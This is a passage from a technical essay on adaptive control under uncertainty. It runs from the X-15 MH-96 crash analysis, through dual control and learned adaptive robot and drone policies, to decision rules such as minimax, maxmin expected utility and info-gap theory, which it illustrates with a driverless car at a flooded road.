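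The MH-96 worked well in most respects. On a simulator, it gave acceptable handling to versions of the X-15 that pilots could not otherwise control. In flight, pilots rated it about the same as the fixed-gain system on the other two aircraft for most of a mission, and better where the air was thin. During re-entry, its higher gain damped oscillations before aerodynamic forces built up. One pilot called the aircraft "vastly superior" in ballistic flight and re-entry. Over 65 flights, only two lasting failures affected its performance.

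But most of the time the gain was not at its critical value. The gain changer reacted to electrical noise, turbulence and the pilot's movements as it did to an approaching instability, so it lowered the gain when nothing was wrong. On one flight, electrical noise degraded control so much that the pilot switched to manual rocket thrusters. Slack in the mechanical linkages suppressed the small oscillations, so during re-entry the gain could instead stay at its maximum while the control surfaces became more effective.

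Excessive gain was dangerous because the actuators could turn the tail surfaces no faster than 26 degrees per second. According to NASA, a large or rapid command could saturate the electronics and mask the oscillation that the gain changer monitored. The gain then rose past its critical value, and the oscillation grew until the surfaces were moving at their maximum rate. At that rate, the oscillation sustained itself. The same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so an oscillation in pitch could leave no control over roll. Engineers had recognized this problem early in development.

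### The flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams flew the X-15-3 on its 65th flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr give a timeline of the mission in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*.

| Minutes after release | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 | An experiment in a wing-tip pod begins to arc and disturbs the electrical system for almost three minutes |
| 1:21 | Adams reports warning lights for the flight computer and instruments |
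| 1:33 to 1:53 | He rocks the wings as planned but exceeds the specified angles, and the nose starts to drift to the right |
| 2:21 | He reports losing the pitch and roll dampers |
| 2:44 | The aircraft is near its peak altitude of about 80 kilometres |
| 2:58 | He takes direct control of the thrusters with a second stick |
| 3:54 | He reports a spin |
| 4:23 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an inverted dive |
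| 4:30 | The MH-96 begins to drive the tail surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate |
| 4:47 | The aircraft begins to break up |

The electrical disturbance left Adams without reliable control when the aircraft depended on its thrusters. The MH-96 engaged them automatically based on its gain, so noise that lowered the gain probably explains why they worked only intermittently. His main attitude instrument had two modes, and Barshi and colleagues find evidence that he mistook one for the other. He did not correct the drift. Ground controllers had seen erratic data since the first minute, yet 36 seconds before he reported the spin, they told him he was in good shape.

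Adams's aircraft came out of the spin but still had to pull out of the dive. The air was thickening quickly, and the oscillation of the tail surfaces used up the control needed to recover. According to NASA, this was the known saturation problem. The aircraft's motions continued until the forces exceeded the structure's strength, 17 seconds after the oscillation began, and Adams was killed.

Barshi and colleagues identify several contributing failures. Nobody had required environmental tests of the experiment that arced, and they judge that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction. Adams also apparently forgot to disengage the MH-96 when he changed sticks, and disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation. They nevertheless conclude that loads from the oscillation, which the MH-96 produced, destroyed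 the aircraft. In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) also emphasize how electrical and instrument failures affected the pilot's decisions. As of 2014, the accident was the only one in flight to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller, according to Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*.

### Would a modern adaptive controller have saved it?

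Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky tried to answer this by simulation in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*. They modelled the aircraft and reconstructed the MH-96 from published descriptions. They represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80 percent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface, 80 seconds into the run. The simulated aircraft drifted to a heading error of about 15 degrees, left its path near the top of the climb and went into a spinning dive, and the MH-96's gains began to oscillate. However, the wing-rocking manoeuvre did not become excessive in the simulation, and the aircraft never came out of its spin.

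A controller with a proof of stability then replaced the MH-96. It starts from fixed gains designed for ten points along the planned flight path and adds an adaptive correction. When an actuator reaches its limit, the controller calculates how much of the tracking error the limit is causing and adapts only to the rest. Otherwise the parameters would keep growing in response to an error that no parameter can remove. A form of projection also caps their size. With the same failure, the new controller completed the manoeuvre almost as well as with no failure, although the actuators were at or near their limits for long periods.

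The evidence from Dydek and colleagues is much narrower than their conclusion that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller. They chose the 80 percent loss because it reproduces much of the accident, and they say only that the electrical disturbance could have caused it. Their simulation replaces the pilot with an automatic outer loop, so it omits the misread instrument and the forgotten switch. The stability proof also has conditions. Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, show that the system's motions stay bounded if the commands vary slowly enough, which is hard to guarantee for an aircraft coming out of a spin.

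The new design accounted for limits on how far a surface can move, whereas the X-15's surfaces had reached a limit on how fast they can move. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), a later article by the same three researchers, also describes a controller built around limits on distance. Annaswamy and Lavretsky were among those who later added limits on speed. In *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019), Gaudio, Annaswamy and colleagues put a filter in the control path to handle rate limits and modified the adaptive law to match. Still, the reanalysis shows convincingly that the MH-96's method of searching for the edge of instability was avoidable, and that an adaptive controller needs an explicit model of its actuators' limits.

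### Later flight tests

NASA returned to adaptive control in the 2000s as a way to keep damaged aircraft flying. On a modified F-15, software imitated a jammed tail surface while a neural network adjusted the controller. Pilots flew in formation with another aircraft, with and without the adaptation. The adaptation generally improved the response in pitch, but with it the pilots tended to overcorrect in roll, each correction setting off the next. The controller and the pilot were both adjusting to the same failure, and a stability proof for the controller alone does not cover the two together.

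A follow-on programme, which finished its flights in January 2011, used a modified F/A-18 and much simpler adaptive laws. The simplest had one adjustable parameter for pitch and one for roll, and two others added complexity in stages. Pilots compared them with a non-adaptive controller under simulated failures that reduced the aircraft's damping or caused pitch commands to produce roll. The designers used few parameters because engineers have to predict the controller's behaviour before anyone agrees to fly it. NASA also tested an L1 controller on a remotely piloted, jet-powered scale model of an airliner. The model remained controllable after software removed much of its natural stability.

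These flights are better evidence than simulation because they include real noise, delays and pilots. But the failures were imitated, the crew could switch them off, and the altitudes and speeds were chosen for safety. The flights show that adaptation can improve the handling of an altered aircraft once it is in steady flight. It remains uncertain how well adaptation would work in the first seconds after real damage.

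### Actions that steer and inform

An adaptive controller learns from the motion its own actions produce. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum built a theory on this in 1960 and called it dual control. Every action both moves the system and reveals something about how the system responds. The best action for the next second may reveal so little that the controller performs worse for the rest of the run.

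In the system x_next = 2x + b u + noise, the deviation x doubles at each step unless the control input u corrects it, and b is either +1 or −1 with equal probability. The expected square of the next deviation is 4x² + u² plus a constant, so a controller that minimizes it chooses u = 0. This input reveals nothing about b, so the controller chooses 0 again at the next step. Ignoring the noise, a deviation of 1 centimetre passes 50 centimetres at the sixth step, even though every choice minimized the expected square of the next deviation.

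A dual controller would push by 4 centimetres at once. The machine moves either to 6 centimetres on one side of the line or to 2 centimetres on the other, and these outcomes are easy to tell apart with noise of 1 centimetre. The result reveals b, so the controller can cancel the deviation at the next step.

The same thing happens in a milder form when the direction is known but the strength is not. If b has mean B and variance P, the best immediate correction is 2 B x / (B² + P), the formula that applies to an unpredictable gain. It shrinks as P grows. But a gain that is merely unknown can be learned, and an action u changes the variance according to

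1/P_new = 1/P + u²/W,

where W is the variance of the noise. With P = 1 and noise of 1 centimetre, a push of 1 millimetre reduces P by 1 percent, a push of 1 centimetre halves it, and a push of 5 centimetres reduces it by 96 percent. A cautious controller can therefore get stuck. Uncertainty makes its actions small, small actions reveal little, and if b is also changing slowly the uncertainty increases and the actions shrink further. Engineers call this turn-off.

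In Feldbaum's theory, a controller makes the ideal compromise by treating its own uncertainty as part of the state and planning for how each action will change both the system and that uncertainty. The calculation is too large to carry out except in very small problems, because the controller has to consider every belief it might hold later. Practical controllers approximate it, often by adding small test signals to their corrections.

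### Why learning needs excitation

Test signals are also necessary because feedback can hide information the controller needs. Suppose a machine's deviation x follows dx/dt = a x + b u, with a and b unknown, and the controller applies u = −4x. The deviation then changes at the rate (a − 4b) x. This rate is the same for a machine with a = 2 and b = 1 as for one with a = 6 and b = 2, so no amount of data from this controller can distinguish them. If the controller lowers its gain to 2.5, the second machine becomes unstable while the first remains stable.

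Theorists therefore require persistent excitation, which means that over every time window of some fixed length, the signals must vary enough in every relevant direction to identify all the parameters. Good control makes this condition harder to meet, because a machine kept close to its intended path produces little information about its dynamics.

Satharasi and colleagues weaken the requirement by storing data. Their controller keeps a fixed number of past records and accepts a new one only if it adds information about the combination of parameters that the existing records determine least well. The motion then has to be informative only for a limited period. However, the method assumes constant parameters. If conditions change suddenly, the stored records describe the old system, and the controller has to discard them and gather new ones just when it most needs accurate data.

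The machine in the running example needs room to move while it gathers measurements. Near its line, it can recover from a full-strength test push of 0.1 seconds in the wrong direction. At 32 centimetres or more from the line, the same push moves it too far to recover. Gentler pushes are less dangerous but slower, because information grows with the square of the push's strength, so a push half as strong needs four times as many measurements. At 40 centimetres, if the machine does nothing, it has 0.11 seconds before it can no longer recover. That is enough time for one measurement at a rate of ten per second.

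## Learned policies that adapt to new conditions

A machine with time for only one measurement cannot learn unfamiliar dynamics, but it might recognize dynamics it was trained on. Engineers can train a policy in simulation under many conditions so that, once deployed, it only has to identify which of them apply.

The simplest version is domain randomization. A simulator randomly varies physical quantities such as friction, load and motor strength. Reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward, then trains a single policy to do well on average. The policy does not receive the values the simulator drew, so it learns one way of acting that works tolerably across the range. It tends to be overcautious, like a robust controller, but it lacks a robust controller's guarantee because training improves average performance, not worst-case performance.

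### Rapid Motor Adaptation

Rapid Motor Adaptation (*RMA*; Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) gave the policy an estimate of its current conditions. The method controlled the A1, a 12-kilogram four-legged robot that walked without a camera. All training took place in simulation, in two phases.

In the first phase, the simulator supplied 17 true values that a real robot lacks: the load and its position, the strength of each of the twelve motors, and the friction and height of the ground. One network compressed these into eight numbers. A second network, the policy, combined them with the robot's joint positions, tilt and previous action to choose a target angle for each joint. Reinforcement learning trained both networks together over 1.2 billion simulated steps, which took about a day on a desktop computer.

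The second phase replaced the privileged information with estimates based on the robot's recent commands and movements. A given command moves a leg differently on ice and on carpet, so a record of these contains evidence about the ground. Kumar and colleagues trained another network, the adaptation module, to estimate the eight numbers using the last half-second of this record. The simulator provided the correct numbers, so supervised learning was enough. They generated the practice runs by letting the policy act on the module's own estimates, which were useless at first. The training data therefore included plenty of stumbling, which is missing when a policy only copies good demonstrations.

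On the real robot, the module updated its eight numbers ten times a second, and the policy chose an action a hundred times a second using the latest numbers.

The module did not have to estimate the actual friction or load, because the policy only needs enough information to adjust its behaviour. Two sets of conditions can produce the same motion, as when a weak motor behaves like a heavier load, and then it is impossible to tell them apart from any record. In simulation, estimating the physical values directly worked worse than ignoring them.

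| Policy | Successful simulated runs |
|---|---|
| Given the true conditions | 76.2% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 73.5% |
| Domain randomization alone | 62.4% |
| Estimating the physical values directly | 56.5% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation with the module switched off | 52.1% |

In these tests, the conditions changed about once a second. Adaptation closed four-fifths of the performance gap between domain randomization and a policy that was given the true conditions. But even the policy given the true conditions failed in almost a quarter of the runs, so most of the failures that remained with adaptation had little to do with errors in identifying the conditions.

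After a sudden change, the module's record takes half a second to fill with new data. If the machine in the running example made no useful correction in that time, it would drift from 1 centimetre off the line to 2.7, which is harmless, but if it started more than 18 centimetres off, it would be lost before the record was full.

Kumar and colleagues also poured oil on a plastic sheet and wrapped the real robot's feet in plastic. In one run the robot began to slip after about two seconds, the estimate shifted, and the robot regained its normal rhythm with more force in its knees. The estimate stayed at its new value while the surface was slippery. The failures they describe came from large disturbances, such as a sudden drop on a staircase or rocks that caught several legs at once, and they concluded that a reliable walking robot also needs vision.

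### Searching, reweighting and remembering

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, prepared a repertoire of behaviours instead of a single adaptable policy. Over about two weeks, an algorithm tried 40 million gaits on a simulation of their six-legged robot, always undamaged. It sorted the gaits by how much of the time each leg touched the ground and kept the fastest of each type, about 13,000 gaits.

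When the real robot detected that it had slowed down, it tried the gait with the highest predicted speed and measured the result. A statistical model then revised the predictions for that gait and similar ones. If a gait that relied on a missing leg failed, the predictions for other gaits that used that leg also fell, so one trial could rule out many similar gaits. The search stopped when a gait reached 90 percent of the highest speed still predicted for any gait. With damaged legs, this took a median of eight trials.

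Neural-Fly, a controller for drones in wind, adapts a much smaller part of what it has learned. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, modelled the force of the air on a drone as

force = a₁ φ₁ + a₂ φ₂ + …

A network computes the features φ from the drone's motion and motor commands, and the coefficients a depend on the wind. The network was trained on 12 minutes of real flight in six steady winds of up to 6.1 metres per second. During training, a second network predicted the wind from the features, and the first network was penalised when the prediction was right. This pushed information about the wind out of the features and into the coefficients. In flight the first network stays fixed, and a classical adaptive law updates only the coefficients, 50 times a second. Having so few numbers to adjust also made it possible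 to prove that the controller is stable.

In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one transformer to adapt through memory, using about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some of them on wheels. The policy receives no description of its body. Its memory covers up to 18 seconds, compared with a few tenths of a second in earlier walking policies, and a fall doesn't erase it. Because the reward in training added up over several attempts, the policy could earn more by using an early attempt to learn how its body worked. Feldbaum's dual control calculates how to balance the same two aims, learning about the system and controlling it.

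In simulation, Liu and colleagues tested the policy on models of ten existing robots that it had not been trained on. It averaged 0.96 immediately and 0.98 after five seconds of practice, on a scale where 1 means reaching the goal. Specialist policies, each trained on one of the robots, averaged 0.99. Liu's group and the others also made drastic changes to real machines.

| Study | Change at test time | Time to adapt | Result |
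|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Oily sheet, feet wrapped in plastic | Under 1 s | Crossed in 90% of runs |
| Kumar and colleagues | Stairs on a hiking trail | Under 1 s | Descended in 70% of trials |
| Cully and colleagues | One or two legs damaged or missing | 66 s (median) | Speed rose from 0.03–0.05 to 0.17–0.24 m/s |
| Cully and colleagues | Robot arm with faulty joints, 14 versions | Under 2 min | Found a way to reach the target |
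| O'Connell and colleagues | Wind twice as strong as in training | Continuous | 8.7 cm average error |
| Liu and colleagues | Knee locked while walking | 2–3 s | Walked on three legs |
| Liu and colleagues | Lower legs cut off | 7–8 s | Walked on what remained |
| Liu and colleagues | Two-legged walking without ankle motors | Three attempts | Walked stably on the third |

We cannot use these results to rank the methods by reliability. Kumar and colleagues counted failures, but ran most indoor tests only five times. Cully and colleagues measured speed, and a robot missing two legs still moved at 0.12 metres per second, near the bottom of the range of speeds. O'Connell and colleagues averaged errors over six laps after a warm-up lap, so their figures exclude the first seconds of adaptation. Liu and colleagues give no failure rate for their real robots.

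The slower methods also need a machine that survives its mistakes. A six-legged robot can stand still between trials, and a small walking robot can fall and get up again. The search took 66 seconds, more than 30 times as long as it would take to lose the machine in the running example.

### Whether varied training covers the unknown

Kumar and colleagues wrote that training "should encompass what the robot will encounter in the real world", but their robot carried 12 kilograms with a high success rate after training with loads of no more than 6. In simulation, Liu and colleagues tested robots on twice the range of random variation used in training and found that the robots stayed upright longer the more time they had to adapt.

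Neural-Fly's results suggest that learned features help less as conditions move further from those in training. In a steady wind of 4.2 metres per second, within the training range, its average error was 29 percent lower than that of the best controller without learned features, compared with 14 percent lower at 12.1 metres per second. However, its error was 33 percent lower in a wind that varied between 6.1 and 10.9 metres per second, even though all the training winds were steady.

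All these tests extended the range of a quantity that had already varied in training. In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (2025), Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues argue that the harder problem is a new kind of change. The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, which people can measure with probabilities, from uncertainty, which they cannot. The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning assumes that a system will be used in the same world it was trained in, so it does not account for unknown unknowns.

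Training on many tasks relaxes that assumption less than it appears to, because the researcher still has to specify the distribution of tasks. The ideal agent for that distribution acts to identify its task, then carries out a solution it learned in training. Rapid Motor Adaptation fits this description closely. Training of this kind doesn't reward the ability to solve a task that no one anticipated.

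Lehman and colleagues add that training can make a system more fragile. An aircraft that carries just enough fuel to reach its destination does slightly better on a normal day, so a policy optimized on normal days would learn to carry no reserve. They also doubt that generalization is the right response to novelty. A network might classify a new species of mushroom as edible because its measurements fall between those of edible species, but the sensible choice is not to eat it.

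Lehman and colleagues contrast the "anticipate-and-train" approach of most machine learning with evolution, which they describe as "diversify-and-filter". Evolution works without forecasts. It keeps producing organisms with different ways of surviving, any of which may fail, and it can change any part of them, including how they learn. Each new organism also changes the surroundings of the others, which tests them in unplanned ways. Over long periods, the lineages that remain are those that withstood many surprises. Zebra mussels from Europe, for example, reached the North American Great Lakes in ships' ballast water in the late 1980s and spread rapidly, although conditions there were far from those in which they had evolved.

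Evolution is limited as a guide for a single machine because it works by eliminating the species that fail, and an operator cannot sacrifice most of a fleet to learn which cars survive a flood. The mussel example also reflects survivorship bias, since people rarely notice a species that dies on arrival.

Liu and colleagues take the opposing view that a policy trained on an enormous range of bodies has to learn general strategies for identifying its situation and adjusting to it. They compare this to the way language models trained on huge amounts of text learn to pick up new tasks from a few examples. Their best evidence is the locked knee, because no three-legged robot appeared in training. But variety alone was not enough, since a different type of network with the same training averaged only 0.37 on the ten simulated robots.

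This reply is convincing for walking. Training had varied the joints' limits and control strength, so a locked knee was an extreme case of something familiar, and the policy coped with it in seconds. But the aim of walking stayed the same, and a fall immediately showed that the policy had failed. Neither was true in CoinRun, where the coin moved and the agent ran skilfully to the wrong place. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the range of robots by hand, and that this may be difficult for other tasks.

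A machine can also use diversify-and-filter on its own predictions and behaviours. Cully's robot did so when it discarded gaits that failed. *Self-Adaptive Learning and Model Predictive Control for Tracking Unknown Dynamics* (Navsalkar, Zhou and Tzoumas, 2026) applies the idea to a drone that follows a moving target. The drone trains several predictors from scratch during the flight. Some learn and forget quickly, which suits an erratic target, while others learn slowly but capture a smooth path more accurately. The drone relies more on whichever has recently predicted best. Averaged over all the targets, every competing method had a tracking error at least 38 percent higher. The paper includes a proven bound on the drone's expected regret, which gets worse with prediction errors and with each change in the target's behaviour. The proof assumes that the target does not react to the drone,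 although the experiments included targets that did.

### Learners that bound their own error

A policy that adapts well in most conditions can still be wrong with no outward sign. In two papers from 2026, the learner estimates how large its error could be, and the machine acts cautiously while that estimate is large.

Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation*, consider a drone whose network learns the force of the wind during flight. A tube-based planner needs a bound on the network's remaining error over the next half-second. Adaptive conformal inference can widen such a bound after each miss, but it is hard to apply here because the drone cannot measure the error in a predicted force directly and must wait half a second to check a half-second forecast.

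Their method therefore compares where the drone went with where its model would have taken it, and records the largest discrepancy S that built up over any part of the last half-second. It keeps ten thresholds and updates them in turn, as the result for each one arrives:

q_new = q + η × (1 − α) if S exceeded q, and q_new = q − η × α otherwise.

Here α is the permitted share of misses and η is a step size. The last step converts q, a limit on accumulated error, into a limit on the error at any instant. This requires a known cap L on how fast the error can change. For small q, the limit at any instant is √(2 L q), so quadrupling L doubles this limit.

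In the long run, the bound is guaranteed to hold at least a fraction 1 − α of the time. This guarantee assumes that the drone measures its full state, that L is correct, and that the planner can always find a safe action, whatever the current bound is. A broken propeller would violate the cap on L, and a bound that widened near an obstacle could leave no safe action.

Cherenson and Panagou tested the method only in simulation, on a five-second flight through a narrow gap in changing wind. The bound held 98.8 percent of the time, above the 90 percent target. When they estimated the bound a different way, it held only half the time and the drone hit an obstacle. When they switched off the learning, the bound widened and the drone could not pass through the gap, so the method was cautious as intended. But the method updated each threshold only about nine times during the flight, so its long-run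 guarantee gives little assurance for a flight this short.

Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, flew a similar system on a real 38-gram drone. A network learns the disturbance during the flight, and a conformal method uses about the last second of data to bound the network's error. A control barrier function, which alters the drone's commands to keep it out of forbidden areas, then assumes the worst disturbance within that bound. The drone therefore keeps further from obstacles when the bound is wide.

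The paper gives two ways to calculate the bound. One comes with a proof, which assumes known limits on how fast the disturbance and the drone's path can change. The other is an approximation that estimates the disturbance from differences between successive measurements, so it is only as accurate as that estimate. In simulation, neither version let the robot enter the forbidden area. When the disturbance changed over time, the proven version kept the robot an average of 2.6 metres from the obstacle, compared with 1.6 metres for a robust controller without a learned model and 0.4 metres for the approximate version. The proven version was therefore more cautious than the controller it was supposed to improve on. The approximate bound took about ten seconds of data to reach its target of 60 percent.

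Pan and colleagues used the approximate bound for the physical tests, with a target of 90 percent. The drone flew figures of eight past two obstacles, in a 7.6 metre-per-second wind from three fans, and had to stay at least a metre from the centre of each obstacle. They tested each controller five times.

| Controller | Time inside the forbidden area | Average distance from its edge |
|---|---|---|
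| Robust, without a learned model | 0.06% | 27 cm |
| Earlier adaptive designs | 53% | 6 cm |
| Neural Barriers, training begins after 4.2 s of data | 1.43% | 18 cm |
| Neural Barriers, training begins after 20 s of data | 0.38% | 16 cm |

Neural Barriers was far safer than the earlier adaptive designs, but it did not keep the drone safe at all times, despite the claim in the paper's abstract. The drone was unsafe for 1.43 percent of the time, or about two seconds of a 150-second flight, and its deepest intrusion averaged about 12 centimetres. The robust controller was safer still, but it kept a greater distance.

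Both methods calculate the bound from recent errors, so it can widen only after a change has caused errors. In Cherenson and Panagou's method, each threshold can rise by only one step every half-second. With Neural Barriers, larger errors set the bound once they make up a tenth of the last second's data, and the next update may take another tenth of a second. The machine in the running example has 0.05 seconds to spare at 45 centimetres from its line, and would have 0.2 seconds if it were 1 centimetre away.

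## Choosing an action when the probabilities are unknown

A machine that has no time to learn more still has to act, so it needs a rule for choosing between actions whose results it can't predict. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, distinguished risk from uncertainty by whether similar cases exist. An insurer can calculate the frequency of house fires from records of similar houses, but some situations are too unusual to be grouped with others in this way.

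Knight added that the distinction doesn't change how people act in a single isolated case, because they turn their opinion into rough odds and act on those. He thought few decisions were isolated, apart from those that stake a whole fortune or a life. Unlike a passenger in one car at one flooded road, a fleet operator can pool the results from thousands of puddles its cars encounter.

### Three rules at a flooded road

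Suppose a driverless car detects water ahead and can proceed, turn back or stop. The penalties here are invented, on a scale where losing the car in deep water scores 100. Stopping has a high penalty in the last column because another vehicle may hit the car from behind.

| Action | Shallow water | Deep water | Way blocked, fast traffic behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Turn back | 45 | 45 | 55 |
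| Stop | 5 | 5 | 70 |

In the training data, these three situations had frequencies of 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08. The expected cost of an action is the average of its costs, weighted by these frequencies. The expected cost of proceeding is 0.02 × 100 + 0.08 × 50 = 6.

Under the minimax cost rule, the car chooses the action whose highest cost is lowest, without using the frequencies. Minimax regret doesn't use them either, but it replaces each cost with a regret, which is the cost minus the lowest cost the car could have achieved in the same situation. Stopping has costs of 5, 5 and 70 in the three columns, and the lowest possible costs are 0, 5 and 50, so its regrets are 5, 0 and 20.

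| Action | Expected cost | Highest cost | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | **6** | 100 | 95 |
| Turn back | 45.8 | **55** | 45 |
| Stop | 10.2 | 70 | **20** |

Each rule leads to a different action. Proceeding has the lowest expected cost, but only if the frequencies and costs are about right. Stopping would have a lower expected cost than proceeding if deep water cost more than 310 instead of 100, or if its true probability were above 6.2 percent instead of 2.

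Minimax cost, which the statistician Abraham Wald introduced in the 1940s, can be extremely cautious. Turning back has a lower expected cost than stopping only if the chance of a blocked road is above 73 percent, nine times its frequency in training. *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (Sniedovich, 2007) illustrates the problem with an example in which the reader may open only one sealed envelope. Wald's rule picks an envelope that holds either 201 or 202 dollars over one that holds anywhere from 2 dollars to several million.

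*Anatomy of a Misguided Maximin/Minimax Formulation of Info-Gap's Robustness Model* (Sniedovich, 2008) treats minimax regret, proposed by the statistician Leonard Savage, as a variant of Wald's rule. Minimax regret avoids some of the excess caution of Wald's rule, but its choice can depend on options that nobody would take. Suppose the car could also drive onto the verge, at a cost of 90 in shallow or deep water and 5 if the way is blocked. The lowest cost in the last column falls from 50 to 5, which raises the highest regret of stopping to 65 and that of turning back to only 50. The car now turns back, although it would not choose the verge, which has a highest regret of 90.

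An older rule, Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, gives every situation the same probability. The car would then stop, at an expected cost of 26.7. But the answer depends on how the designer divides up the situations. If the table had separate columns for five kinds of blockage, each with the same costs as the current blockage column, the car would proceed.

### Widening the set of probabilities

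A designer can use a set of distributions, called an ambiguity set, as a middle course between trusting one distribution and ignoring probability altogether. The car calculates each action's expected loss under every distribution in the set and picks the action whose highest expected loss is lowest. Economists write the rule in terms of utility instead of loss and call it maxmin expected utility.

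Gilboa and Schmeidler gave this rule its foundation in 1989, in response to an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability explains this preference, because if red is less likely than one half in the second urn, black is more likely than one half. A set of probabilities can explain it, since the worst case for red and the worst case for black can be different mixtures.

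Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's choices follow the maxmin rule, for some set of distributions, if and only if those choices satisfy a short list of axioms. Most are standard, such as consistent rankings. A less familiar one, uncertainty aversion, is that a mixture of two equally attractive gambles is at least as good as either. For example, someone who tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on has an even chance of winning, whatever the second urn contains. The theorem shows that the rule is coherent, but an engineer still has to decide which set of distributions to use.

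One simple set assumes that the training frequencies are right with weight 1 − ε and that any distribution at all applies with weight ε. An action's worst expected cost is then

(1 − ε) × (expected cost in training) + ε × (highest cost).

| ε | Proceed | Turn back | Stop | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 45.8 | 10.2 | Proceed |
| 0.1 | 15.4 | 46.7 | 16.2 | Proceed |
| 0.2 | 24.8 | 47.6 | 22.2 | Stop |
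| 0.5 | 53.0 | 50.4 | 40.1 | Stop |
| 0.8 | 81.2 | 53.2 | 58.0 | Turn back |
| 1 | 100.0 | 55.0 | 70.0 | Turn back |

The choice is to proceed when ε is below 0.12, stop when it is between 0.12 and 0.70, and turn back when it is above 0.70. An engineer who can't defend an exact value of ε might still be confident that it lies between 0.12 and 0.70, which is enough to choose stopping.

A stricter rule ranks one action above another only if it is better under every distribution in the set. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a preference that meets this rule "objectively rational" and the maxmin preference "subjectively rational". Once ε passes 0.04, proceeding is better under some distributions in the set and stopping is better under others, so the stricter rule does not rank them, even though a car in moving traffic has to do something.

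Worst-case rules can also recommend choosing at random. If ε is 1, a car that proceeds with probability 1/6 and otherwise turns back has a worst expected cost of 54.2, slightly lower than the 55 for always turning back. The math is correct, but a company would struggle to explain to a regulator why its car chose at random whether to drive into a flood.

### Info-gap theory

All these rules require the designer to say how wrong the probabilities might be. Info-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, reverses the question. The designer sets the worst acceptable result and asks how wrong the estimate could be before an action fails to achieve it. In Ben-Haim, *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?*, the robustness of an action r is

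ĥ(r, G_c) = the largest h for which cost(r, q) ≤ G_c for every q in Q(h).

Here q is the uncertain quantity, G_c is the highest acceptable cost, and Q(h) is a set of possible values of q that starts from the best estimate and grows with h. The best action is the one with the greatest robustness.

Suppose the chance of a blocked way is exactly 0.08, but the chance of deep water may be higher than 0.02 by some error h, which lowers the chance of shallow water by the same amount. Proceeding then has an expected loss of 6 + 100h. Stopping has an expected loss of 10.2 whatever the error, because its loss is 5 in both shallow and deep water.

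| Highest acceptable expected cost | Error that proceeding tolerates | Error that stopping tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | Never acceptable |
| 8 | 0.02 | Never acceptable |
| 12 | 0.06 | Any |

With a limit of 12, the car should stop. With a limit of 8, proceeding is the only acceptable action, though it tolerates only a small error. The row for 6 illustrates Ben-Haim's point that a predicted result has no robustness, since the slightest unfavourable error makes the outcome worse than predicted.

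The ranking depends on which number may be wrong. If the error is instead in the probability that the way is blocked, and the limit is 12, proceeding stays within the limit for errors up to 0.12, while stopping does so only up to 0.028, so the car should proceed.

One of Sniedovich's two objections is that info-gap theory is not new, because its calculation can be rewritten as a case of Wald's rule. Ben-Haim (2010) accepts that either method can describe choices made with the other, but argues that they use different information and can lead to different decisions. Wald's rule requires a limit on how wrong the estimate could be, while info-gap requires a limit on acceptable cost. Suppose the estimated chance of deep water is wrong by at most 0.03. Proceeding then costs at most 9, compared with 10.2 for stopping, so a system using Wald's rule would proceed, but one using info-gap with an acceptable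 cost of 12 would stop.

Sniedovich's more serious objection is that the analysis starts from a single estimate and works outwards only until an action fails. Under severe uncertainty that estimate may be worthless, and the region around it may be a tiny part of what is possible. In Sniedovich's example, an investor divides money between two assets and needs a return of at least 10. If the estimated returns are 16 and 14, info-gap puts 60 percent in the first asset, but with other estimates that share can be anywhere from zero to 100 percent. Extending the range of possible returns beyond the region examined doesn't change the robustness score.

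Ben-Haim replies that the analysis is not local, because the sets usually expand without limit except for quantities with natural limits, such as probabilities, and that it never assumes the estimate is correct. This reply is only partly convincing. Info-gap does not fix a neighbourhood in advance, but it still ranks actions by how wrong the estimate can be before they fail. If engineers took the 0.02 from a dry city and the car is now in a monsoon, the error could exceed the 0.06 that proceeding tolerates.

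Ben-Haim has also proved that, under certain conditions, the more robust action is more likely to succeed. The action's outcome must depend on a single uncertain number and change in only one direction as that number increases, and the sets Q(h) must match the unknown probability distribution, a condition he calls coherence. He suggests that competition could select decision-makers whose sets happen to match, but that doesn't help a car in its first flood. The dispute continues, and Sniedovich (2022) repeated the objections in a review of a later chapter by Ben-Haim.

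Info-gap is more useful where physics sets the acceptable limit and the estimate has some basis. The machine in the running example must stay within half a metre of its line. When it is 40 centimetres from the line, full correction brings it back for any growth rate below 2.5, so the estimated rate of 2 can be too low by just under 0.5. At 10 centimetres, the estimate can be too low by just under 8. An engineer can use these figures without guessing how likely any growth rate is.

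### Building the set from data

Distributionally robust optimization applies the maxmin rule to sets built from samples. The designer collects data, forms the observed distribution P̂, and chooses the action x that solves

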